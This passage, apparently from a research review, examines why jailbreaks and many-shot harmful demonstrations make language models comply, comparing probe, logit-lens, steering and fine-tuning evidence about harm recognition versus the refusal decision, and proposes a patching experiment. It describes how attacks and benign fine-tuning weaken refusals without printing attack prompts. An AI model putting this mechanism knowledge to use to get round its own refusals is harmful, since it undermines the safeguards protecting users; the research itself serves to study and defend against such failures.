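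He et al. reach the more pessimistic conclusion that successful attacks generally work by making a model represent harmful requests as safe. Their probes distinguished plain harmful prompts from safe ones with about 99% accuracy from around layer 10 of Llama-2-7B. The same probes often classified attack prompts as safe in the early layers, and for some attacks in every layer.

But these probes read the last token of the prompt, which may belong to the chat template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the template's last token reflect the model's decision, and Cao and colleagues found that the harm reading weakened there but stayed intact at the request. If the probes read that token, a "safe" reading could mean only that the model was about to comply. This probably explains some of the disagreement but not all of it, since *HARC* measured harmfulness at the end of the request and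 still found that it fell under two attacks.

Demonstrations seem less likely than these two attacks to hide that a request is harmful, because they leave the request in plain words. They could still change how the model represents the request, since the request's tokens can attend to everything before them. After 100 exchanges in which dangerous questions get ordinary answers, another dangerous question might look less unusual.

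### Why a readable feature may go unused

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model refuses whenever one number in its activations, r, is above zero, and another number, h, is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. If the later layers don't use h, a probe can still identify harmful requests perfectly from h, but changing h would never change a reply.

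The length probe in the study by Cao and colleagues may have detected information that the model does not use when deciding whether to refuse. Just before the reply, the probe could tell long requests from short ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but models presumably don't refuse requests for being long. Halawi and colleagues consider the logit lens more meaningful than a probe because it reads only what the model's own output step can use. However, the logit lens can miss information that later layers have not yet converted into a form the output step can use.

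A probe may also measure something other than what it is named for. The 2026 study *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measured a harm direction at the last token of the request in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, which token came last explained how strongly a prompt registered as harmful. Requests that end in different words or punctuation could therefore appear to differ in harm. Cao and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because averaging over all the tokens of a request preserved at least 90% of the original separation.

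Interventions are better evidence that models can use the information a probe detects. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by steering along the harmfulness direction. *HARC* fine-tuned models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, and the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. The training also included examples of refusal, which may account for some of the improvement.

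### What would settle the question for demonstrations

The studies of harmfulness and refusal mostly used methods other than demonstrations to make refusal fail, so their evidence about demonstrations is indirect. They make it plausible that harmful demonstrations change the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm.

Chen and colleagues saw activations drift as demonstrations accumulated, but this doesn't show which account is correct, because they read activations only at the final token and the competing accounts predict the same drift.

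A more informative experiment would apply frozen probes to a fixed request after different numbers of harmful demonstrations, both at the end of the request and just before the reply. If the probes' harm score stayed high at the request but fell before the reply, the demonstrations would mainly be changing the model's decision about whether to comply. If the score fell at both points, they would also be changing its recognition of harm. Patching could then test for a cause by copying an activation from a run with demonstrations into a run without them, to see whether that single vector is enough to make the model comply. Researchers call a vector that carries a demonstrated task a task vector.

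Benign demonstrations would give a sharper test of implicit gradient descent, because narrow training data can't fully explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues found that general instructions did more damage than narrow tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, 1,600 examples from any of three instruction datasets raised compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, and the separation in the harm reading before the reply fell to about a third of its original size. Dai and Patel found that benign demonstrations made the same model refuse more. If reading examples works like training on them, benign demonstrations should weaken that harm reading too, but the model's behavior suggests they would leave it intact or strengthen it.
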